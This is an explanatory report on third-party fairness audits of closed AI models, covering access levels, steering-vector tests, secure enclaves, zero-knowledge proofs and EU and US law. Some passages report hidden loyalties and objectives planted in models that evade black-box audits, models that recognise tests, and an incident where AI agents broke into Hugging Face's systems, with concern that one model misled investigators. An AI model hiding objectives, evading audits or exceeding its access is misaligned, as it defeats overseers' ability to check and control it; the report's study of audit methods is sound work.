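In a small white-box condition, Astra also audited two of the clean neural networks with their weights loaded in the tool, and wrote a formula for what each one computed. These formulas reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% when Astra could only send queries. This is weak evidence about access, since it covers only two networks and neither had a planted flaw. Reading the weights couldn't have revealed the planted flaws, because the researchers added the flaws to the predictions and didn't change the weights.

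The same researchers' earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), is more informative on this point. They trained small networks on simulated patients and gave Astra either the weights or only the predictions, with a calculation tool in both cases. One network underestimated the risk for women farmers over 65, which is the sort of fault a fairness auditor looks for. It did so because its training data under-recorded deaths in this group, to imitate a place where families take dying patients home. Astra identified the group in all six runs with the tool, and over the whole study it did as well with predictions as with weights. Without the tool, it had to work from the printed weights, which it managed for networks with 353 weights but not reliably for those with 3,457.

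Both studies show that a capable auditor can find a fault in a model's outputs without looking inside, but they are weaker evidence about the interview model than they might seem. A clinical model takes 25 numbers and always returns the same exact risk for the same patient, so an auditor can vary one fact at a time and immediately see even a tiny effect. The closest equivalent for a language model would be the log-probabilities of its scores, which the best closed models don't return. The planted faults were also properties of the outputs. Astra could discover that a model underestimated the risk for women farmers, but its task didn't include explaining what inside the network caused this.

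### Biases that ordinary output tests miss

There is some evidence from language models in favour of Casper and colleagues. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, simulated decisions in court cases, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The standard black-box test swapped words that indicate a person's group. For the white-box test, the researchers removed such words or made them neutral, took out whatever the activations still encoded along a direction v for gender or race, and put back a chosen amount λ:

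h′ = h − (h·u)u + λv,

where u is v scaled to length one. They scaled v so that values of λ from −1 to 1 covered the range the model normally produces. If the decision changes as λ changes, it depends on that direction.

The white-box test consistently showed substantial dependence on protected characteristics, even where the standard test indicated little or no bias. As in the audit of Texas teaching applications, swapping a few explicit words leaves other signs of gender in place. Because the direction includes these looser associations by design, a model could be reacting to a stereotyped trait and not to gender, but Cyberey and colleagues report that changing the direction had little effect on other factors relevant to the decision.

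They then confirmed the bias with a different black-box test, which showed that it did reach the outputs. The standard test had missed the bias because it changed the wrong words. Internal access helped here mainly by showing that there was a bias to look for. An auditor could use activations in the same way to choose which paired tests to run, and a customer could then repeat those tests through the ordinary interface.

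Goyal and colleagues mention a similar result from a 2025 auditing game, in which teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team limited to the interface did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

### The least access for each question

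Paired tests are enough to detect a penalty on hedging, and log-probabilities would only make them cheaper to run. An auditor who suspects that the penalty arises because the model treats hedges as a sign of incompetence can gather indirect evidence from outputs, but testing the idea directly requires changing the activations to see whether the penalty shrinks. Permission to read the activations isn't enough, since a probe can show only that the model encodes something. To find out why the model learned the habit in the first place, the auditor would need outside-the-box information, such as the ratings of hedged answers that the provider used in training.

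An employer can test whether a bias follows a particular employee without seeing inside the model, but it has to control the history that the model receives, so that it can swap hers for a colleague's. Deciding whom to test is harder. Swapping histories for a whole workforce of 1,000 would cost about $240,000 at GPT-6 Astra's prices. If an employee complains, the employer knows whom to test, but an outside auditor may not know whose name to try. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that black-box audits missed a loyalty planted in language models unless the auditors knew whom it favoured. Activations might help to identify the employees whose histories affect the model most, but that is speculation.

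An employer that runs its own memory software can delete notes to check whether the bias is stored there. If the provider runs the software and hides the individual notes, the employer can compare results with memory on and off but can't identify which note is responsible.

It is hard to confirm that an auditor tested the model customers use. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the weeks before its release, so an evaluator with early access may test a version that nobody ends up using. White-box access doesn't solve this, because a provider could show an auditor one set of weights and run another. There are several methods for identifying a model from its answers, and *KBF* (2026) describes their weaknesses. A dishonest seller can recognise a fixed set of test questions and forward them to the genuine model, or train a cheaper model to pass. Honest sellers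 can look suspicious too. One study compared 34 pairs of providers that served the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed more than answers from different models do.

These methods can therefore raise suspicion, but to confirm that the two models are the same, an auditor needs the provider's records of which weights were used for each request, and a way to check those records. The employer largely avoids this problem by testing through its everyday account.

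An auditor can rule out a fault only in a limited sense. Enough queries can put an upper limit on an average gap, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for Black-sounding names in hiring, but no level of access can currently show that gender never affects any applicant's score. Full access would only let the auditor search more widely for applicants whose scores are affected.

In the table below, "experiment" means researchers have answered the question, or a very similar one, with that level of access. "Reasoning" means the answer follows from how models and tests work, without a direct test.

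| Question | Least access that could answer it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a penalty for hedging? | Black-box | Experiment |
| What causes the penalty? | White-box for the process inside the model; training records for its origin | Reasoning for hedging; experiments on race and gender in open models |
| Does a bias follow a person? | Black-box, with control over the person's history | Reasoning |
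| Is the bias stored in memory? | Black-box, with the ability to read and delete stored notes | Reasoning for one person; experiments on prejudice against groups |
| Was the audited model the deployed one? | Outside-the-box: the provider's records, with a way to check them | Reasoning; experiments show the limits of black-box checks |
| Is the average gap below a set limit? | Black-box, with enough queries | Experiment |
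| Is the fault absent in every case? | None is enough | Reasoning |

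## Ways for a third party to audit a closed model

To find out why the interview model marks down hesitant applicants, an auditor would have to change the model's activations and see whether the scores change. Only the provider can allow this, and it has several reasons to refuse.

### Why providers refuse access

A provider's trade secrets include how it designs and trains its models. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that a competitor could profit from this knowledge, and from training data that is expensive to collect, such as human ratings. They add that a provider may have less respectable motives, such as hiding its training data to protect itself from copyright claims, or staying vague about model versions so that it can show evaluators one version and sell another.

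A competitor can imitate a model by distillation, which requires only a large number of the model's answers. Theft of the weights would be worse, because whoever copies them has the model itself. User privacy is also a concern, because training data may contain what people wrote on the provider's other services, and data-protection law may restrict sharing it with an auditor. Charnock and colleagues add that protecting sensitive material during an audit takes staff time, and that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another.

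These reasons apply to some kinds of access much more than to others. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risks of each kind, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without the access, "medium" that the access helps substantially, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. These are the ratings most relevant to a fairness audit, with a dash where they rated no such risk:

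| What the auditor gets | Theft of the model | Copying of the provider's methods | Accidental exposure | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs, including log-probabilities | Medium | Low | Low | – |
| Reading activations and weights | High | Medium | High | – |
| Changing activations or weights | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | High | Medium |
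| The provider's test data and results | – | Medium | High | Low |

The full matrix has no column for users' privacy either, and privacy comes up only as a risk of exposing sensitive training data. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical.

The matrix also combines kinds of access that a fairness audit could separate. Reading a model's internals gets a "high" rating for theft because someone might take the weights, but an auditor who measures one direction in the activations for 500 pairs of interview answers takes far less. Changing the internals gets a "high" rating for tampering because an attacker could plant a backdoor that affects every later user, but an ablation lasts for a single run and leaves the weights unchanged. Neither rating is a good reason to refuse the hedging audit if the weights stay on the provider's machines.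 The objection to sharing training data is stronger, although the auditor might need only a summary, such as the average human ratings of hedged and plain answers.

Two of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe support this distinction. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Meta had given out copies of its model, but an auditor of the interview model would not need a copy. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models through large numbers of automated queries. Any customer can send queries, so turning auditors away does little to prevent distillation.

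### What auditors need to hide

An auditor has secrets too. Bucknall and colleagues describe the resulting conflict in terms of sets. If P is the information that a party wants to keep private and R is the information that it requires from the other party, there is a *mutual privacy problem* when

P(provider) ∩ R(auditor) ≠ ∅ and P(auditor) ∩ R(provider) ≠ ∅.

In the hedging audit, the auditor needs access to activations, which the provider guards. The provider wants to check that the auditor stays within the agreed limits, but if it watched the audit, it would learn which answers make up the test. It could then train its next model to score those 500 pairs equally and leave the penalty in place for everyone else. The employer already sends real transcripts to the provider, so the auditor has to hide only which ones belong to the test and what it changed in them.

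Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. An AI provider would not need such software, since it usually knows when an outsider is testing its model. Some providers promise not to keep certain customers' data, but it isn't clear that an evaluator could verify this.

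Keeping the tests secret from the provider can limit what auditors find. After an early outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a provider could give much of that help without seeing the tests, by offering more access and information. They also suggest a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though both sides would have to trust the same organisation.

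### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two scales published in January 2026 might help an auditor and a provider agree on terms. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, which combine access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model that is significantly more capable than the last.
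- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in capability or a release that depends on the result.

Time can be considered a third aspect of access. External reviewers may get no time before a release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days.

These levels don't fit a fairness audit very well. An auditor needs AL3 access to the activations to test the cause of the hedging penalty, but has no use for a description of the provider's security. People also interpret the levels differently. Hurel and colleagues adopt them but place the raw reasoning text at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access. A contract for "AL1 access" might therefore include or exclude this text, which could be the most useful evidence about a reasoning model.

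The other scale, the four *AI Assurance Levels* in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), grades how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation more broadly. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for leading AI developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no audit can currently assure an applicant that the provider did not deceive the auditor.

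Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. A biased score could count as unintended behaviour, but discrimination has no category of its own. Most outside access so far has likewise served safety testing, though fairness auditors can borrow the same arrangements. The employer would benefit from the paper's recommendation that a finding lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, for instance because the provider has updated the model.

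### Working on the provider's premises

An auditor who works at the provider's offices can use its systems without removing the model's weights. The provider can limit the remaining risks with non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and escorts. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few evaluators embedded in companies, who have extensive access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but more independence.

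An investigation in the summer of 2026 showed how much an outside audit depends on its terms. During a cybersecurity test in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could establish.

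OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had asked them to add. It could redact any non-public information from their report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. The investigation did not cover how the agents' behaviour arose in training or how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

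Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The visit was planned for two days, but when they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. It let them publish only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so they paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

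METR had asked for more. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it proposed that outsiders be able to run every model involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data. A full investigation might take weeks or months. An auditor would need much the same access to learn how the interview model came to penalise hesitation, and would have found out little about this under OpenAI's terms.

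The investigators also checked whether their evidence was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. An auditor of the interview model could do a similar check by comparing scores obtained at the provider's offices with those from the employer's everyday account.

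A clean result from an audit on these terms would mean that competent people found no fault in what the provider showed them, on the questions it had agreed to. That result would be of some use to the employer if the report states what the auditors could not see.

### Running the auditor's tests remotely

A provider could let an auditor work remotely through an interface that runs the auditor's tests on the model's activations and returns only the results. Charnock and colleagues describe this kind of *structured access* as a way to offer some grey-box and white-box tools without releasing the weights.

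For the hedging audit, the auditor would send the 500 pairs of answers and a program that finds the hedging direction and removes it. The provider would return the average gap in scores without the edit, with it, and with random directions removed instead. These results reveal very little about the model. A model with 80 layers and 10,000 numbers per token in each layer produces 8 billion activations for a single 10,000-token transcript, but the auditor needs only a few averages and their standard errors. Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, such as interfaces limited to the agreed task, logs of each session and passwords that expire.

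The computing might be affordable. An audit would take 12,000 runs to score both versions of 500 answers under 12 conditions: with no edit, with the hedging direction removed, and with each of ten random directions removed. At GPT-6 Astra's price of 20 cents for a long transcript, the runs would cost $2,400. Edited runs would probably cost more than ordinary ones, and building the service would cost far more than using it once.

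But the auditor would have to take the provider's word that it ran the program, and on the right model. The provider would also see the test. Bucknall and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier proposal for a flexible interface, under which the provider had to read and approve all of the auditor's code. The auditor could partly hide the purpose of the test by mixing the hedged pairs with many unrelated ones. It could also include a prompt that tells the model to deduct points for hedging. If the service still reported no gap, something would be wrong with it.

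### Secure hardware

A *secure enclave* is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. A provider and an auditor can use one to run a test with some protection from each other. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a *hash*, or digital fingerprint, of the software it is running. Before sending anything in, each side checks that the fingerprint matches the software it expects. The provider then loads the model and the auditor loads the test. The enclave runs only code that both have approved and releases only the results they agreed on.

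*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial involving Anthropic, the UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. They used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of a secret model, and public biology questions in place of secret test questions. After setup, the evaluation took under two hours, though it used only five questions.

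In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a closed commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret prompts about hazards such as weapons, self-harm and hate speech. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of prompts.

They put the extra computing at under 5%, a figure from the chip maker NVIDIA, not from their own measurements. Legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Another inconvenience, according to Charnock and colleagues, is that everyone involved in an enclave test has to be online at the same time.

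Half of the researchers worked for Google, and AVERI had to trust the company in ways that an ideal enclave would avoid. AVERI could not inspect some of Google's code for running the model, because it was proprietary and the team decided that replacing it would take too much work. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

The pilot used one NVIDIA chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips.

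The pilot tested only prompts and answers, but an enclave could in principle also run the hedging ablation, since it will run any program both sides approve. The auditor could then keep the 500 pairs secret, which the remote service would not allow. A clean result would be good evidence that the approved software ran and found no gap, but it would not show that the weights inside the enclave were those that scored the employer's applicants. To show this, the provider could publish a fingerprint of the weights and run its customers' requests on hardware that reports the same fingerprint.

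### Cryptographic proofs

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider could show that a calculation on its weights gave a certain result without revealing the weights. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this called ZkAudit. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint of the weights that prevents the provider from changing them later. An auditor then names a function, and the provider computes it and returns the result with a proof.

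In the employer's case, F could be the demographic parity gap on a set of transcripts x with known groups A. The provider would prove that

Δ = F(w, x, A) and hash(w) = c,

where c is the published commitment. Anyone could then check whether Δ is within the tolerance η. The order of the steps matters, because a provider that saw the transcripts before committing could adjust the model to pass.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make zero-knowledge proofs efficient for large language models. With these proofs, an honest provider can always convince an honest auditor of a true claim, a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of proving a false one, and the auditor learns nothing else about the weights. The paper uses them to prove that a committed language model reaches a stated value of its training objective on public text, which measures how well the model predicts text, not whether it is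 fair.

ZkAudit could audit a simple recommender system for as little as $10 and an image classifier for $108. These prices don't apply to the interview model. The image classifier was a version of MobileNet, which is small enough for a phone, and proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

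The employer would need a proof only that the model ran correctly, not that the provider trained it correctly, which is substantially harder to prove according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). But a reasoning model might write 2,000 tokens before each score, so a proof covering 500 pairs, or 1,000 scores, would have to account for 2 million tokens and the random draw that selected each one.

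Existing proofs of fairness have other limits. *Certified but Private* (2026) reviews several. FairProof proves a local form of fairness, but its preparation goes through every possible combination of active and inactive neurons, and 100 neurons could have about 10³⁰ combinations. FairZK and OATH prove fairness from aggregate statistics, which gives weaker guarantees. Confidential-PROFITT proves that a provider trained a decision tree, a much simpler kind of model, under a fairness constraint.

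A valid proof would be the strongest evidence any arrangement could give that the committed model has a certain gap on certain transcripts. It would not cover other transcripts, and the provider would need a further proof with each score to show that applicants faced the same model. F can be any function, so it could include an ablation, but a proof that the provider removed a direction correctly cannot show that the auditor chose the right direction. ZkAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which many providers keep secret.

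### Checking the provider's own tests

The provider could instead run the fairness tests itself and have an outsider check them. This protects users' privacy best, because the outsider may not need to read many conversations. OpenAI's study of users' names, for example, used 1.1 million private prompts and included versions of its models from before reinforcement learning. It comes close to a fairness audit with internal access, but OpenAI's own researchers ran it. An outside auditor could have chosen a random sample of those prompts, rerun the comparison on OpenAI's machines and had people rate the pairs of responses again. New human ratings would have been especially useful for the comparisons of Hispanic and white names, where GPT-4o's ratings agreed poorly with people's.

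The auditor would also need a record of the tests the provider ran but did not publish. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the top scorer. A provider that measured the hedging penalty in 27 ways could likewise report the smallest penalty it found. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures instead of only checking the company's choices.

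If the auditor checks only the published tests, a clean result means the provider reported them correctly. The employer would learn something about its own use of the model only if the provider had tested the model on interview transcripts, which the provider might have no reason to do unless a customer asked.

### Testing an open model instead

If the provider refuses every request, an auditor can study a model with downloadable weights as a stand-in. This poses no risk to the provider and gives the auditor full white-box access to the stand-in for the price of renting computers. Karvonen and Marks took this approach when they edited race and gender directions in open models.

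An auditor who tests an open model in place of a closed one cannot easily tell whether the two work the same way. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, from the same provider, reacted differently to hedged answers, and an open model from another company could differ more. Finding no bias in the open model therefore does not prove that the closed model that scored the applicants is unbiased.

A fault in the stand-in is more useful, because it suggests what to look for in the closed model. If the auditor finds that an open model penalises hedges mainly when the applicant has described a mistake, the employer can write pairs of such answers, with and without hedges, and send them to the closed model. If the same pairs produce large gaps in both models, the explanation for the open model's behaviour becomes more plausible for the closed one, though two models can give similar scores for different reasons.

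### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under most of these arrangements, the provider can decide who audits it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that outside evaluations are generally voluntary, so a provider that dislikes an evaluator's terms can decline to take part.

An auditor that does not charge a fee can still depend on the company's goodwill. METR does not take payment from companies for such assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. METR also says that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

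Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want a body that sets standards for auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits, but these safeguards would limit auditors as well as providers.

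The employer could pay instead, but it would also prefer that the audit find no unfairness, because it may be held responsible for the rejections. A group representing applicants would prefer the opposite and would probably have less money. Whoever pays, the auditor should choose the transcripts and publish the result whatever it is.

Customers could also share the cost. If 200 employers that score interviews with the same model each paid $5,000, they could offer an auditor $1 million. Together they might also persuade a provider to cooperate when it would ignore any one of them. They would first have to find each other, which would be much easier if the provider disclosed its customers.

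## Who can require a provider to grant access

An employer can ask a provider to allow the hedging audit, but the provider can usually refuse. The European Commission has the clearest legal power to overrule a refusal. In the United States, hiring discrimination laws mostly apply to employers, and the newer laws that target providers deal with catastrophes.

| Instrument | Who can demand something | What the provider must give | Does it cover discrimination? | Status in December 2026 |
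|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | Access, up to and including the weights | Possibly, as a systemic risk | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Companies that build on the model | Documentation | Only indirectly | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | Companies that build high-risk systems | Information and technical access, by agreement | Yes | From December 2027 for hiring |
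| New York City, Local Law 144 | The city, from employers | Nothing | Yes, by sex and race | In force |
| Frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois | The states | Safety frameworks and incident reports, plus audits in Illinois | No | California in force, the others from 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody | An outside auditor, voluntarily | No | Deadline of December 31 |

### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

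Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra to check whether the provider complies with the AI Act, if the provider's written answers have not settled the matter. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a provider risks a fine if it gives misleading answers or refuses access. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

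The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies the access that the Commission can ask for, including the weights, the source code and the means to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the system. These experts could therefore run the whole hedging audit, including the ablation.

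The expert could also keep the 500 pairs of answers secret, because the Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the tests. This solves much of the mutual privacy problem, but without logs a provider would find it harder to notice that someone had copied its weights.

Whether the Commission could use this power to investigate unfair scoring is less certain. The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not forbid a model from marking down hesitant speakers, so the case would probably have to rest on systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk to include harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale, and its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination. A hedging penalty in a model that thousands of employers use might qualify. But the code of practice that providers can follow to show compliance singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological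 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Commission would therefore have to argue that discrimination is also a systemic risk.

An employer cannot order such an evaluation but may be able to complain. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that have built a system on a general-purpose model and believe that the model's provider has broken the Act. Complainants must give their names and reasons. Rejected applicants and employers that only bought a finished hiring product cannot use this channel.

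### What EU law offers to companies that build on a model

Under the Act, an employer that connects a closed model to its own scoring software is the "provider" of a high-risk system. If the employer buys the software from a vendor, the vendor is the provider. This section calls that provider the *builder* to avoid confusion with the company that trained the model.

A builder already has a right to some documentation. *Article 53* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the model's provider to give builders a good understanding of its capabilities and limitations, subject to protection for trade secrets. *Annex XII* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents, including a general description of the model and information about its training data, but not the results of bias tests. The provider must keep a fuller file for the authorities, covering its evaluation results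 and any methods it used to detect bias in its data. A builder could argue that a known hedging penalty is a limitation the provider should disclose, but Article 53 does not clearly oblige the provider to look for one.

The European Commission's *Article 25* could give a builder more, because it requires the builder and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply with the Act. Compliance involves fairness, since builders of high-risk systems have to examine their data for bias and report how accurate the system is for particular groups.

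Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that under such agreements a provider might share the results of bias assessments, known gaps in its data, the scope of its testing, and how the model's performance varies between uses. It might also give notice of updates and share logs when the builder suspects a problem. The builder of the interview system could ask whether the provider has compared scores for hedged and plain answers, and could request a warning before the model changes.

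However, a request must be necessary for a specific legal duty, which probably rules out access to activations in most cases. The builder can measure a gap between men and women with its own transcripts. It would use the activations to explain the gap, and a provider could reply that the Act requires the builder to find and correct bias, not to trace it through the model's layers. Schnurr proposes letting a builder ask for more when the supplied part has more influence on the system's risks. That would help the employer, since the model does nearly all the scoring.

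Providers may also be able to avoid these duties. A separate rule in Article 25 applies when someone turns an existing general-purpose system, such as a chatbot, into a high-risk one. Since July 2026, it has specifically required the original provider to disclose known failure modes and give targeted technical access for testing. But it doesn't apply if the provider has clearly said that its system must not be put to high-risk use. The rule on written agreements has no such exception, but Schnurr argues that suppliers should have one unless they knew of and accepted the high-risk use. A right to information would be of little use to an employer if the provider responded by forbidding it to use the system to score interviews.

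Another difficulty is that an employer that uses a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the company that trained it. Schnurr would let requests pass from one contract to the next, but notes that the Act says little about what suppliers further up the supply chain owe each other.

None of this helps the employer yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the duties for this class of high-risk system will start on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, the Act's original date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms the new date for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment. Article 25 is in the same chapter of the Act, so a builder probably cannot insist on a written agreement before then either.

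The law that delayed these duties, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also makes outside testing easier by extending the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. That basis previously covered only builders of high-risk systems. It now also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore use data on applicants' ethnicity to compare their scores without the provider's cooperation, provided this is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

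### New York City's bias audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined it for discrimination within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. But the law places these duties on employers and employment agencies, and gives the auditor no right to anything held by the company that trained the model.

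The required audit is a calculation on the tool's outputs. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides each share by the share for the highest-scoring group. The result is the adverse impact ratio, with a score above the median counted as selection. The auditor calculates it for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes one below 0.8, the usual warning level, has met this requirement, although other discrimination laws still apply.

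Because the audit covers only these groups, *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it a disparate impact audit instead of a bias audit. The audit would reveal a hedging penalty only if the penalty fell much more heavily on one sex or race. Women's extra hedging might cause a small gap, but other differences between applicants could easily hide it. The audit would also miss a bias against one person.

Employers that use the same tool can share an audit, as long as each contributes any past data it has. Sharing saves money but works poorly for closed language models, because two employers may use the same model with different scoring instructions, and a pooled result could hide a gap that only one set of instructions produces.

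Few employers seem to have published audits. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the other companies may have been breaking the law, but some may have decided it did not apply to them. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. An outsider usually can't tell which explanation is right.

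DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". A vendor's post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city's consumer and worker protection agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. It also reports that the agency received two complaints in two years, and that when investigators made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line, staff directed only three correctly.

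Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the agency has gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions are among its priorities. The fine per violation is small, but each day of unlawful use counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 days could owe roughly $125,000 to $374,000. The risk of such fines gives an employer a good reason to commission an audit, but it still cannot make its provider take part.

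### State laws on discrimination and on frontier models

Illinois has separate laws covering employers' use of AI and the safety of frontier models. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the state's Human Rights Act has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires notice that AI is in use. The safety law will require large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will examine the companies that hold the weights, but they will probably have no reason to test interview scores because the law concerns safety.

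California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Lower scores for hesitant applicants, even across the whole state, would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise requires safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents.

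Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination came closer to what an employer needs. As passed, it required developers of high-risk systems to tell their customers about known risks of discrimination and how they had tested for them, and the state's attorney general could ask for the same information. It protected trade secrets and gave no outsider access to a model's internals. It was unclear when the provider of a general-purpose model would count as the developer of a high-risk system. The legislature postponed the law's start to June 30, 2026, to allow time for changes. The 2024 text is therefore an example of what a state could demand, and may differ from what now applies.

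A lawsuit can sometimes provide access that these laws do not. An applicant who sues an employer in a US federal court can subpoena documents from the provider, even though the provider is not a party. The judge can narrow or reject the subpoena if it is too burdensome or would expose trade secrets. A request for existing tests of hedged answers seems more likely to succeed than one for new experiments on the model's activations. The applicant would first need a plausible claim, which is hard to build from a single score.

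### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the Trump administration that included a commitment to use outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines that followed in December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its safety controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

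The published commitments do not mention discrimination. The controls are meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. An executive order the president signed in June has a similarly narrow purpose. Newsday reported that it lets the government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees.

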